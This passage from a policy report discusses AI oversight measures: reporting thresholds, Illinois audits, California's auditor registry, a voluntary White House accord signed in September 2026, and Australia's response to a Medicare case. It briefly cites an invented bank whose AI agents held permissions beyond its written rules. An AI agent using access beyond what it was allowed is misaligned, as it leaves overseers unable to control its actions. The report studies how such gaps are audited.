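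High reporting thresholds keep authorities from getting more reports than they can handle, but they can also hide a pattern. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how a reporting system could record harm spread across thousands of people that may be invisible in any one case. For example, a hundred wrongful rejections might each look like a clerical error. A quarterly count of reversed decisions, with the reasons for them, would suit such harm better than a report on each case.

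#### Auditors

Illinois's requirement goes further than disclosure because it lets an outsider examine the company. Its effect will depend on whether the auditor can choose which records to read and whether the state can make a company fix the problems she finds. An audit of written procedures would probably have passed the invented bank, because its rules correctly reserved doubts about identity for staff. The problem was its agents' permissions, which an auditor would have found only by comparing the rules with the software or the traces.

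California's registry lets a company, or a customer who relies on an audit, check that the auditor has identified herself to the state. Registration doesn't prove that she can recognise a faulty trace, and the registry can't require a company to hand one over. The two states' measures would be more useful together, because the other state's would create demand for audits and California's would make it easier to find out who carries them out.

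#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reports that it is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor reported that a company had waited 29 days to tell a foreign government about a break-in, the board could order faster notices in future, but the accord would give that government no right to them if the board did nothing.

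Australia's government responded to the Medicare case with a taskforce and a rapid review. It could repair its own portal, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. The government will find it harder to change how OpenAI runs its agents. According to Information Age, the case has given the government more reason to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.
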